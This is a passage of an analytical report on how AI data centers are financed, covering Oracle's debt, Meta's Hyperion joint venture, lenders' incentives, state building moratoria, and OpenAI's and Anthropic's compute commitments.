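Even so, Oracle's debt has grown quickly, from $92.6 billion in May 2025 to $108.1 billion that November and $129.5 billion by May 2026. In September 2025 it sold $18 billion of bonds, including a batch that pays 6.1 percent and falls due in 2065, many chip generations from now.

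In the quarter that ended in August 2026, Oracle paid $1.43 billion in interest, or about 4.6 percent a year on its debt, and its operating income was 4.7 times that amount (Oracle, 2026). Its capital spending was $28.5 billion, which exceeded its cash from operations by $5.4 billion. That cash totaled $23.1 billion, but $11.4 billion of it was customer prepayments that accountants treat partly as loans. Without them, the shortfall would have been almost $17 billion. Oracle expects spending to keep rising in fiscal 2027 and the years after, according to a company statement quoted in *Oracle, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

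Oracle has started to rely more on its shareholders and customers. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity and then issue no more bonds that year. It raised $30 billion within days, according to Oracle (2026). In the summer it sold $20 billion of new shares and repaid $4.2 billion of borrowings, so its debt fell to $125.3 billion. Equity rose from 25% to 35% of its combined debt and equity in three months. The new shares reduced existing shareholders' claim on future profits, while bondholders gained more protection against losses without giving anything up.

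Many of Oracle's largest customers now also carry the risk that chips become obsolete. For most of the equipment in the big AI contracts Oracle signed last winter, the customer either pays for the chips in advance or buys them and supplies them to Oracle. Oracle loses little if customer-supplied chips become obsolete.

Oracle does bear the risk that a tenant leaves or cannot pay. It has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and its OpenAI contract alone is worth $300 billion. OpenAI signed for about five years, while Oracle disclosed in December 2025 that its future data-center leases would run for fifteen to nineteen years. Moody's rated Oracle two steps above junk in February 2026, with a negative outlook. A further downgrade would raise the interest Oracle pays on new bonds and could force some funds to sell the Oracle bonds they already hold.

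### Meta rents Hyperion and guarantees its value

Hyperion is a data-center campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved it into a special-purpose joint venture. Funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns 20 percent. The venture's financing company sold about $27 billion of bonds that pay 6.58 percent and fall due in 2049. The bond manager PIMCO bought the largest share. The rent Meta pays for the campus will repay the bondholders.

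Meta's leases start in 2029 and last only four years, with options to renew for up to 20. American data-center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. The Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) attributes the short term to the life of the equipment. Chips and related hardware last four to six years, so when a lease ends the tenant has to decide whether to keep the building and whether to re-equip it.

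Few investors would lend until 2049 against four years of rent, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. The guarantee covers about $28 billion at the start, declines over time and applies only under certain conditions. If Meta left in 2033 with the guaranteed value at $25 billion and the campus worth $15 billion, it would owe $10 billion on top of the $12.3 billion of rent it had already paid.

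Meta records neither the renewal rent nor the guarantee as a liability on its balance sheet. US accounting rules require a company to include rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a likelihood above 70 percent. They require it to include a guarantee in a lease only if a payout is probable. A company that might either renew or leave can therefore keep both off its balance sheet, although it will owe rent if it renews and may owe money on the guarantee if it leaves. Moody's has said it may add such costs to its own measure of Meta's debt.

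Meta paid extra for this treatment. Hyperion's bonds yielded about 2.25 percentage points more than US government debt, while the 40-year bonds Meta sold in its own name later that month yielded about 1.1 points more. On $27 billion, the difference is roughly $300 million a year. In exchange, Meta kept the debt off its books and gained the right to leave the campus if it makes a payment.

| | CoreWeave | Oracle | Meta's Hyperion |
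|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $46.9 billion of debt | $125.3 billion of debt | About $27 billion of bonds, owed by the venture |
| Interest | 7-7.5% expected on the next secured loan, 9.75% on the April notes | About 4.6% on average | 6.58% |
| Due | April notes in 2031, secured loans mostly within the life of customer contracts | Up to 2065 | 2049 |
| Source of repayment | Customers' rent | The whole company's income | Meta's rent |
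| Who bears a fall in value | Shareholders, then unsecured bondholders | Shareholders, and customers who supply their own chips | Meta up to the guaranteed value |
| Interest cost of a six-month delay on $10 billion | $350-490 million | $230 million | $330 million |
| Position in 2026 | No new unsecured parent debt at current yields | $20 billion of new shares, debt slightly down | Leases due to start in 2029 |

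### Why a lender might prefer slower progress

Owners and lenders can want different things from the same site. The $100 site with $80 of debt illustrates this when we compare a future in which AI advances steadily with one in which it advances fast and unpredictably.

| Outcome | Site is worth | Lender gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Fast progress, demand soars | $160 | $80 | $80 |
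| Fast progress, site becomes obsolete | $50 | $50 | $0 |

If the two fast outcomes are equally likely, the site is worth $105 on average, slightly more than under steady progress. The owner's average payoff doubles to $40, while the lender's drops from $80 to $65. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed this conflict in 1976: owners who have borrowed heavily are drawn to gambles because lenders share the losses but not the gains.

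The loan for shorter contracts shows how this could matter at CoreWeave. A lender might advance $30,000 toward a $40,000 chip and require the principal back in five equal annual payments, while the customer has signed for only three years. When the contract ends, the borrower still owes $12,000. If the chip's market earnings start at $16,000 and fall by 30 percent a year, as in the earlier example of Amazon's and Meta's aging chips, it will earn about $9,300 in the last two years of the loan, too little to repay the rest. If they fall by 20 percent a year, it will earn about $14,700, which is enough. The lender would therefore benefit if chips became obsolete more slowly, even if it never thought about AI safety.

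But most lenders have already protected themselves by contract. CoreWeave's earlier lenders matched the debt to the customer's commitment. Hyperion's bondholders have Meta's guarantee, so they worry mainly about Meta's advertising business. A pause in frontier training might improve their position by letting Meta spend less. Lenders can also charge more or refuse to lend, as CoreWeave found in the autumn. Each of these measures protects lenders faster and more reliably than persuading Congress to slow AI down would.

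A rule that slowed AI could also hurt lenders if it cut their borrowers' income. CoreWeave is the most exposed of these borrowers. Its revenue in the September quarter was $3.66 billion, so if revenue fell by 10 percent and costs stayed the same, its operating income would fall by $366 million, which is more than it earned. Signed contracts would delay the damage, but they protect CoreWeave only while customers can pay. AI developers that depend on new investment might struggle to raise it under a strict cap on training.

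Private credit managers also do more than lend. Blue Owl earns fees on the money it manages, and its funds own most of Hyperion. The firm profits when there are more data centers to finance, so it has a stake in growth that a pensioner with savings in one of its funds may not share.

### What borrowers and lenders have asked governments for

CoreWeave warns investors in its annual report that AI rules could reduce demand for its services, because customers may face "restrictions on the total consumption of compute technology". No US law contains such a restriction. CoreWeave also complains of conflicting rules in different jurisdictions, which fits the industry's case for preemption but does not show that CoreWeave has lobbied for anything. The same pages list power shortages, tariffs and construction delays, any of which could cost the company more than AI rules in the next year or two.

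Oracle's best-known recent intervention on AI policy was its attack on the diffusion rule. In the cautionary statement attached to its September results, Oracle singles out only one field of regulation, health care, where it sells medical records software.

In 2024 Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed before he signed SB 53, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Both decisions came before the Hyperion deal, so the guarantee cannot have caused them. Meta's interests as a developer of models, including open ones, explain them better. The help that mattered for Hyperion came from Louisiana, which created a sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment in 2024 and whose utility regulators in August 2025 approved three gas-fired power plants to supply the campus.

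Federal tax law is worth more to all three companies than any likely change to rules on AI models. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year a company buys it. At the 21 percent federal rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion of tax at once instead of over several years. CoreWeave gains less for now because it is losing money.

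OpenAI, which rents from both CoreWeave and Oracle, has asked the White House in letters for tax credits, loans and other federal support. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" its data-center investments, and the company then tried to withdraw the remark. Federal support for OpenAI would also protect the lenders to CoreWeave and Oracle who depend on its rent.

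Private credit funds and insurers have lobbied hard on financial rules. Fund managers wanted access to Americans' workplace retirement accounts, and in August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to make it easier. Insurers care about capital charges, the money regulators require them to keep in reserve against losses on each kind of investment. In 2024, state insurance commissioners raised the charge on the riskiest slices of asset-backed securities from 30 to 45 percent of their value. The Alternative Credit Council, a trade group for private lenders, commissioned a study that disputed the case for a higher charge. Capital charges directly affect how much data-center debt insurers can afford to hold.

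There is much less evidence on whether lenders have tried to influence model safety rules. Trade associations can lobby without revealing which members asked them to, and some fund managers also own shares in AI developers, so their views may reflect those stakes more than their loans. It is reasonable to conclude that power, taxes and capital charges have been more pressing for these investors, but not that they have no opinion on model rules or that any of them has privately wished for slower progress.

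### Would the losses spread?

Some senators worry more about who pays if AI investors are wrong than about whether those investors influence AI rules. In January 2026, a group of them led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal financial regulators. They asked the council's new AI working group to formally investigate AI debt and compel companies to supply data (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

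The senators expected the trouble to start with neoclouds like CoreWeave, which have no other profitable business. If neoclouds could not repay their loans, private credit funds would take losses. Investors would then lower their expectations for AI companies generally, and short-term lenders to exposed institutions might demand their money back. Forced sales would push prices down further, until banks cut lending to businesses unrelated to AI. Pension funds would be hurt too, since New York's and Pennsylvania's had money in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund for digital infrastructure.

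They also pointed to the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In December 2025, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $151,000 a year, the most since 2009. Insuring the same amount of Microsoft's debt cost $34,000, up from about $20,000 in October. These prices are imperfect evidence of default risk, because banks that have lent to data centers buy swaps to protect themselves, which raises the price even if nobody expects a default.

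Myers West made a similar argument to the Senate in June 2026. She cited a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, that private credit is opaque and tends to serve weaker and more indebted borrowers. She also compared investors' growing use of credit default swaps with the period before the housing crisis.

There is also a strong case that the losses would stay contained, at least if only one company failed. If CoreWeave defaulted and its lenders lost 40 percent of their money, the loss would be about $19 billion, a third of what JPMorgan Chase earned in 2025, and it would be spread across many lenders. Much of the money is also harder to withdraw than the short-term funding that banks relied on in 2008. Oracle's bondholders cannot demand early repayment just because they are nervous. Private funds can limit withdrawals, as Blue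 Owl did in February 2026 at a fund for small investors that lent mainly to ordinary companies. Such limits prevent a run, but they also keep investors from taking their money out when they want to.

In October 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 40 percent in a month. Weeks later, the company was still negotiating a secured loan that it expected to be rated investment grade. Lenders evidently distinguished its better assets from its weaker ones. Because nobody defaulted, the episode shows how lenders treat a worrying borrower but offers little evidence of what they would do after a real failure.

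The containment argument weakens if several borrowers fail for the same reason. OpenAI is a tenant of both CoreWeave and Oracle, and Nvidia has guaranteed some of OpenAI's rent elsewhere. A fall in what customers will pay for AI would hurt all these companies at once.

This possibility could affect safety policy without any lobbying. A limit on AI strict enough to reduce demand for computing might cause some of the losses the senators fear. The more data-center debt pension funds and insurers hold, the more reason lawmakers have to hesitate over such a limit, whatever they think of its merits. Disclosure rules like SB 53 don't pose this problem.

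In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) announced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, a bill that would require regulators to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI debt and shares. The council would have to publish its findings within a year of the bill becoming law, and companies with less than $500 million of exposure would not have to report. The Federal Reserve's November study has since supplied some of the missing figures, mainly for seven large technology companies and the biggest banks. The bill would cover private credit funds and insurers more fully.

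## State limits on building data centers

Lenders to an unfinished data center depend on it opening on time. In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York, Pennsylvania and Texas, two Democrats and a Republican, made on-time openings less certain. Their stated reasons were mostly electricity bills, water and neighbors' complaints. The danger of AI itself was a main stated reason only for a bill in Congress that is unlikely to pass.

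### What each limit stops

New York acted first, on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, about as much power as 40,000 homes use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the pause lasts until another agency finishes a statewide environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. But Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, reported that it would last up to a year. The order does not affect local permits, so a project that needs only a town's approval can go ahead.

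New York's legislature had already passed a broader bill in June. The bill classes any data center of 20 megawatts or more as large but exempts projects that have started construction, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Hochul's order has no such exemption. In early November, the climate coalition NY Renews was still urging her to sign the bill.

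Under Governor Josh Shapiro's *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), Pennsylvania will not issue an environmental permit for a new data center of more than 25 megawatts until the project has all its local approvals. Developers that sign an agreement on energy costs, jobs, openness and pollution get a faster review. Columbia Gorge News described the agreement's standards as legally binding, but developers that refuse to sign can still use a slower route. Aton and Marshall (2026) concluded in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that the order would effectively halt projects that local officials oppose.

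In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers on August 3 and barred them from moving toward a grid connection until it was complete. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. Companies must disclose their subsidies, power and water use, owners and plans to protect neighbors, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). The complete halt ended after 17 days, on August 20, when regulators let ERCOT resume processing projects while it checked them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

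The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, goes much further than the state limits. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release and passed laws on jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The bill would also block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

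| Measure | What it stops | Until when | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | Some state permits, 50 megawatts and up | The state finishes its study | Power bills, water, noise |
| New York's bill, unsigned in early November | Some permits for large data centers | One year | Power, water, community benefits |
| Pennsylvania's order | State permits for projects over 25 megawatts without local approval | The governor changes or rescinds it | Power bills, air, water |
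| Texas's audit | Grid connections, with processing allowed since August 20 | The project passes | Grid reliability, power bills, water |
| Federal bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Congress passes the required laws | AI risk, jobs, power bills |

By early June, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to ban data center development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York's did, but Maine's governor vetoed it. Arizona chose to pause new sales-tax breaks for three years.

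There is evidence for the complaint that data centers raise electricity costs. The grid operator for the region that includes Pennsylvania holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The market's independent monitor attributed $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centers. Customers pay those charges even if the data centers never open.

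### Why a building limit reaches the money sooner

A law like California's SB 53 affects a data center's owner only if an AI developer responds by renting less computing power, and even then a take-or-pay contract can require the developer to keep paying. A limit on construction can take effect before the data center earns any rent, when such a contract may not protect the owner.

Suppose a property developer has spent $100 million on land, engineering and deposits for electrical equipment, $80 million of it borrowed at 9 percent. A year's delay costs $7.2 million in interest, more than a third of the developer's $20 million stake. If the developer never gets a permit and the land and equipment sell for $60 million, it loses its whole stake and the lender loses $20 million.

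Delays can harm a developer before it misses a payment. Construction lenders usually release money in stages, and the law firm Pillsbury advised companies in Texas to consider making a passed audit a condition of the next installment. Under such a clause, a pause at the grid operator would also stop that installment. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, told financing parties to check which contract terms would let a party withdraw. If a building is late and the tenant has the right to leave, the tenant may find space elsewhere, but the landlord still has to repay its debt.

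Three days after Abbott's order, the research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Spread over the 49.8 GW, that is about $300 million per gigawatt, or roughly half a percent of the $50-60 billion that Nvidia gives as the cost of a fully equipped gigawatt. The estimate is probably too high, because regulators later relaxed the halt. But the cost falls first on developers that have not yet sold anything, and half a percent of a finished campus's cost can be a large share of what they have invested so far.

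### Who gains from a shortage of sites

Suppose an operating data center collects $150 million a year in rent and spends $100 million on debt and other costs. If a shortage of new buildings raises its rent by 10 percent, its profit rises from $50 million to $65 million. The owner has to wait for that gain if its tenant has a fifteen-year lease. Neoclouds that rent out chips on short contracts can raise their prices sooner, though they will pay more for buildings when their own leases end.

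A limit on new data centers could make an existing site more valuable but shorten the working life of the chips inside it. When powered space is scarce, the easiest way for an owner to add computing is to replace old chips with new ones that do more work with the same electricity. The federal bill's ban also covers upgrades, so it would protect old chips from replacement better than any other measure here, but their owners would be left with contracts for new chips that they might have nowhere to install.

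Nvidia would lose sales if a shortage of data centers held its customers back, as a shortage of power held back Microsoft in 2025. But a shortage of sites elsewhere would make Nvidia's guarantee on the Ohio campus safer, because another tenant would be easier to find if OpenAI defaulted.

Unlike a developer with one piece of land, hyperscalers can shift some projects between states. They also gain if the rules remove speculative projects ahead of them in the queue for power. Pillsbury expects that well-funded Texas projects may benefit from the audit for this reason. Shapiro's order describes most of Pennsylvania's proposals as speculative, with no identified user.

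New York's pause matters less to the industry nationally than the headlines implied. The roughly 12 gigawatts waiting to connect to the grid in New York equal about 2.5 percent of the requests in Texas. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected projects at $10 billion, while Axios' *N.Y. Governor Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described a single project in Genesee County worth $19.4 billion.

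### How investors and builders responded

Investors mostly kept buying after the three states acted. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reported that shares and private deals were both up. Investors expected much of the opposition to fade after the November elections and thought they could build in other states. A Wall Street executive said, "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election." But New York's and Pennsylvania's orders do not expire with an election.

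Rising prices don't clearly show that investors were ignoring the risk, because many of them own data centers that are already running, and a shortage would make those more valuable. The price of land and loans for sites that still need permits would be better evidence.

In October 2025 Microsoft warned shareholders that community opposition and local moratoria could delay its data center construction. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had delayed or, less often, blocked in the second quarter of 2025.

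Builders have often agreed to pay more to avoid waiting. Within a week of Abbott's order, operators including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara had committed to his standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments near its data centers, Axios reported. The fund is less than 1 percent of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

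A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If that price doubled, the extra annual cost would be about 1 percent of the cost of building and equipping the campus, whereas a year's delay would postpone all of its revenue.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association, reported spending 284 percent more on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Shimel's *Who really pays for America's data-center boom?*. The quarter ended two weeks before Hochul's order, so the spending was not a response to any of the three governors' orders, though New York's bill and the federal one were already public. The filing also covers lobbying on taxes and supply chains, and it does not divide the total by subject.

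The coalition's response to the Ratepayer Protection Act is more informative than its budget. The bill would ask state regulators to consider charging very large new electricity customers the full cost of the plants and lines built for them. The coalition supported the original version, which covered any new site needing at least 100 megawatts, including steel mills. After manufacturers objected, an amendment limited the bill to computing facilities, and the coalition then opposed it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the narrower version 52-0.

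Data centers would have faced much the same charge under either version, but only the first would also have charged the factories that compete with them for power. This fits the theory that companies accept costs their rivals must also bear. The coalition's explanation was that the amendment singled out its industry. Its members may also have feared paying for grid upgrades that exempt factories would use.

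The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a newer group, has argued more directly for construction. In 2025 its co-chair, former senator Kyrsten Sinema, urged officials in Chandler, Arizona, to approve a data center before federal rules took the choice away. The city council unanimously rejected the data center.

### Different allies from the fights over models

More residents attend hearings about a nearby substation than about frontier models. In a June 2026 Echelon Insights poll cited by Axios, 27 percent of voters said they would support an AI data center in their community, fewer than for any other project tested, including a nuclear plant. Politicians in both parties have responded. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin and an ally of President Trump, ran advertisements attacking his opponent for wanting the state to become an AI hub.

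Utilities often side with developers because regulators generally let them earn a return on the plants and lines they build. But they also risk building equipment for customers that never arrive. Shimel cites a Brookings Institution warning that up to half of the large data centers announced for 2026 may not materialize. That risk gives utilities a reason to want deposits from developers, even if they oppose moratoria.

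Building unions want the jobs from data center construction, but some accept conditions on it. Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, endorsed Pennsylvania's standards, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. A rule that requires local hiring and good wages gives his members work that a moratorium would block.

The White House has not taken a consistent side either. Trump attacked Hochul's pause, although his own order against state AI laws had left data center zoning to the states (The Next Web, 2026). He and Hochul agree that the companies should pay for the power they need.

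### A brake on AI, or the wrong tool

People who want AI to slow down have a practical reason to welcome these limits. Training and running models takes data centers, and a town can refuse to allow one without judging whether a model is dangerous. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the federal bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity." The bill's findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Ocasio-Cortez thanked Hochul for New York's pause because it would give lawmakers time to write protections.

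The AI Now Institute supports limits on building data centers partly for financial reasons. Its *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* points to debt and circular deals that could endanger pensions and savings. On this view, lenders' exposure is a reason to stop building sooner, before more people's savings depend on the industry.

As a safety measure, though, a building limit is poorly targeted. New York's threshold is based on electricity, so it covers a bank's servers as well as a cluster that trains frontier models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who argued for governing AI through computing power, advised governments not to regulate computing unrelated to AI. Projects can also move to other states or countries. And a developer short of computing power can keep training models by serving fewer customers, in which case the limit would slow the spread of AI more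 than its growth in capability.

The federal bill avoids some of these problems by covering the whole country and restricting exports. But PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill also ties the end of the pause to labor and climate laws, so the ban could remain even after Congress settled the safety question.

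State limits on data centers can end without anyone making AI safer. New York's pause lifts when the state finishes its environmental study, and a Texas project can proceed once it passes an audit. Residents who oppose data centers because of electricity bills may drop their opposition if companies cover the cost, and seven of the largest AI companies have signed a nonbinding pledge to do so.

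## OpenAI and Anthropic: similar commitments, different politics

State limits on data centers affect OpenAI and Anthropic mainly by delaying their computing power, most of which they rent. The two companies are also the closest available thing to a controlled comparison. Both train frontier models, and both are public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Each has promised its suppliers roughly a trillion dollars, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both. Yet in 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models, while Anthropic endorsed California's.

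### OpenAI's commitments

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect roughly $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. In a March investor document, the company estimated its commitments through 2030 at about $665 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*.

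The drop doesn't show that OpenAI had canceled half its contracts, because a schedule with most of the money due after 2030 would fit both numbers. At an even pace, $1.4 trillion over eight years would come to about $875 billion in the first five, but payments usually start small and rise as buildings open. OpenAI may also have scaled back some plans, but the totals don't show whether it did.

PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, added up the deals by supplier instead. As of April it listed $350 billion for Broadcom, $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $100 billion for Nvidia, $90 billion for AMD and $22 billion for CoreWeave. Some of this is not ordinary debt. OpenAI and Broadcom announced no price for their chip program, so the $350 billion is an estimate of what the chips would cost. The Nvidia figure appears to come from a 2025 plan for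 Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would be money coming in. Without those two items, the total falls from $1.25 trillion to about $800 billion.

PitchBook worries that OpenAI's payments are fixed but its revenue is not. It expected the Oracle contract alone to cost $60 billion a year from 2027. But another PitchBook note put all of OpenAI's committed computing at $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, so even analysts at the same firm disagree about how fast these costs will rise.

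The risks that OpenAI described to investors in March were largely commercial. According to Zawya, the company said that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It also warned about the cost of data centers, its lawsuits with Elon Musk's company xAI, its unusual structure under a nonprofit foundation, and the chance that a conflict over Taiwan would cut off its chip supply.

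### The backstop OpenAI said it didn't want

OpenAI's brief talk of a federal "backstop" began on November 5, 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments for help financing its data centers. By "backstop" she meant a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against each project.

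Suppose the owner of a $50 billion campus could borrow $30 billion at 9 percent, paying $2.7 billion a year in interest. With a government guarantee, it might borrow $40 billion at 5 percent, paying $2 billion a year. The owner would put in $10 billion of its own money instead of $20 billion and still pay less interest. But if OpenAI failed and the campus sold for $30 billion, taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $10 billion owed to the lenders.

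Friar took the word back within hours, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Altman replied that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States.

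Critics then pointed to a letter OpenAI had sent the White House on October 27. The company asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment. Altman's denial was accurate, since the letter did not seek guarantees for OpenAI's own buildings. But the tax credit might have been worth more than a guarantee. If half the cost of a $50 billion campus had qualified, the credit would have been worth $8.75 billion.

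When Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's Ohio leases in August 2026, it supplied much of what Friar had described. Unlike Nvidia's guarantee, a federal one would have cost the government money whenever its own safety rules left the buildings empty. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted a backstop for that reason.

### What the totals for Anthropic count

Anthropic published its prospectus, the filing required before a public share sale, on October 26, 2026. Published totals for its compute spending varied widely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives two totals, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range between them. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic then raised the figure in two amendments, one on November 2, covered in *Anthropic's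 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and one on November 10, covered in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing from the main suppliers | Kahn |
| $542-567 billion | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027, plus $125-150 billion of capacity for 2028-2031 | Forlini |
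| Up to $750 billion | The cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All computing and infrastructure signed for, as of November 2 | Sean |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, as of November 10 | EconoTimes |

Even the largest total is incomplete. According to Sean, Anthropic's table omits the extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031, the $125-150 billion that Forlini included. Adding it would bring the total to $1.03-1.05 trillion, roughly OpenAI's total under the looser counts.

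Anthropic must pay a smaller amount, $276.2 billion, even if it uses nothing. That is 31 percent of the November 2 total and consists of minimums of $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel blocks of Microsoft capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

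That 31 percent is a minimum, because leases and other contracts usually bind the tenant too. The other commitments vary in how binding they are. Anthropic agreed between May and October to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from Musk's SpaceX through 2029. Under the first of those deals, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about three years, or some $45 billion, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice (SpaceX filing, quoted in Willison 2026). If that clause still stands, Anthropic could end the deal after paying less than $4 billion.

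### The chip-leasing vehicle

Anthropic has also begun to arrange its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips. Rent over the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

A deal the press reported before the prospectus came out illustrates how such a lease can work. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion for a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The vehicle would issue $31 billion of senior notes and $4.5 billion of riskier ones, and repay both from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for too little, holders of the riskier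 notes would lose money first, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would support the value behind the senior notes.

Broadcom thus acts as a guarantor for Anthropic much as Nvidia does for OpenAI. The main difference is that Nvidia backs twenty-year leases on buildings and power, while Broadcom backs chips that may have lost most of their value after five years. A vehicle that finances chips is repaid sooner but has less to sell if the tenant fails.

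### Paying the bill without growth

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," but it also expects growth to slow. Kahn reports that most of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, and that in June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly 1 percent of what Anthropic has since promised its suppliers.

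Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, it would take in about $288 billion over the period, $163 billion less than those obligations, before paying any staff. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders selling their shares. The company could perhaps survive four years without growth, but it would end them with almost no cash and about $449 billion of obligations still to pay.

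OpenAI has less financial room than Anthropic. Its $665 billion in commitments through 2030 averages $133 billion a year. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Computing commitments through 2030 | About $665 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Average per year | $133 billion | $106 billion |
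| Revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion a year | $68 billion a year |
| Average bill as a multiple of that revenue | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted operating result that quarter | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.9 billion |

The ratios are rough because the two sets of commitments come from different kinds of document and OpenAI's runs from the start of 2026. They still suggest that both companies have strong reason to fear any rule that slows adoption, and that OpenAI has more reason than Anthropic.

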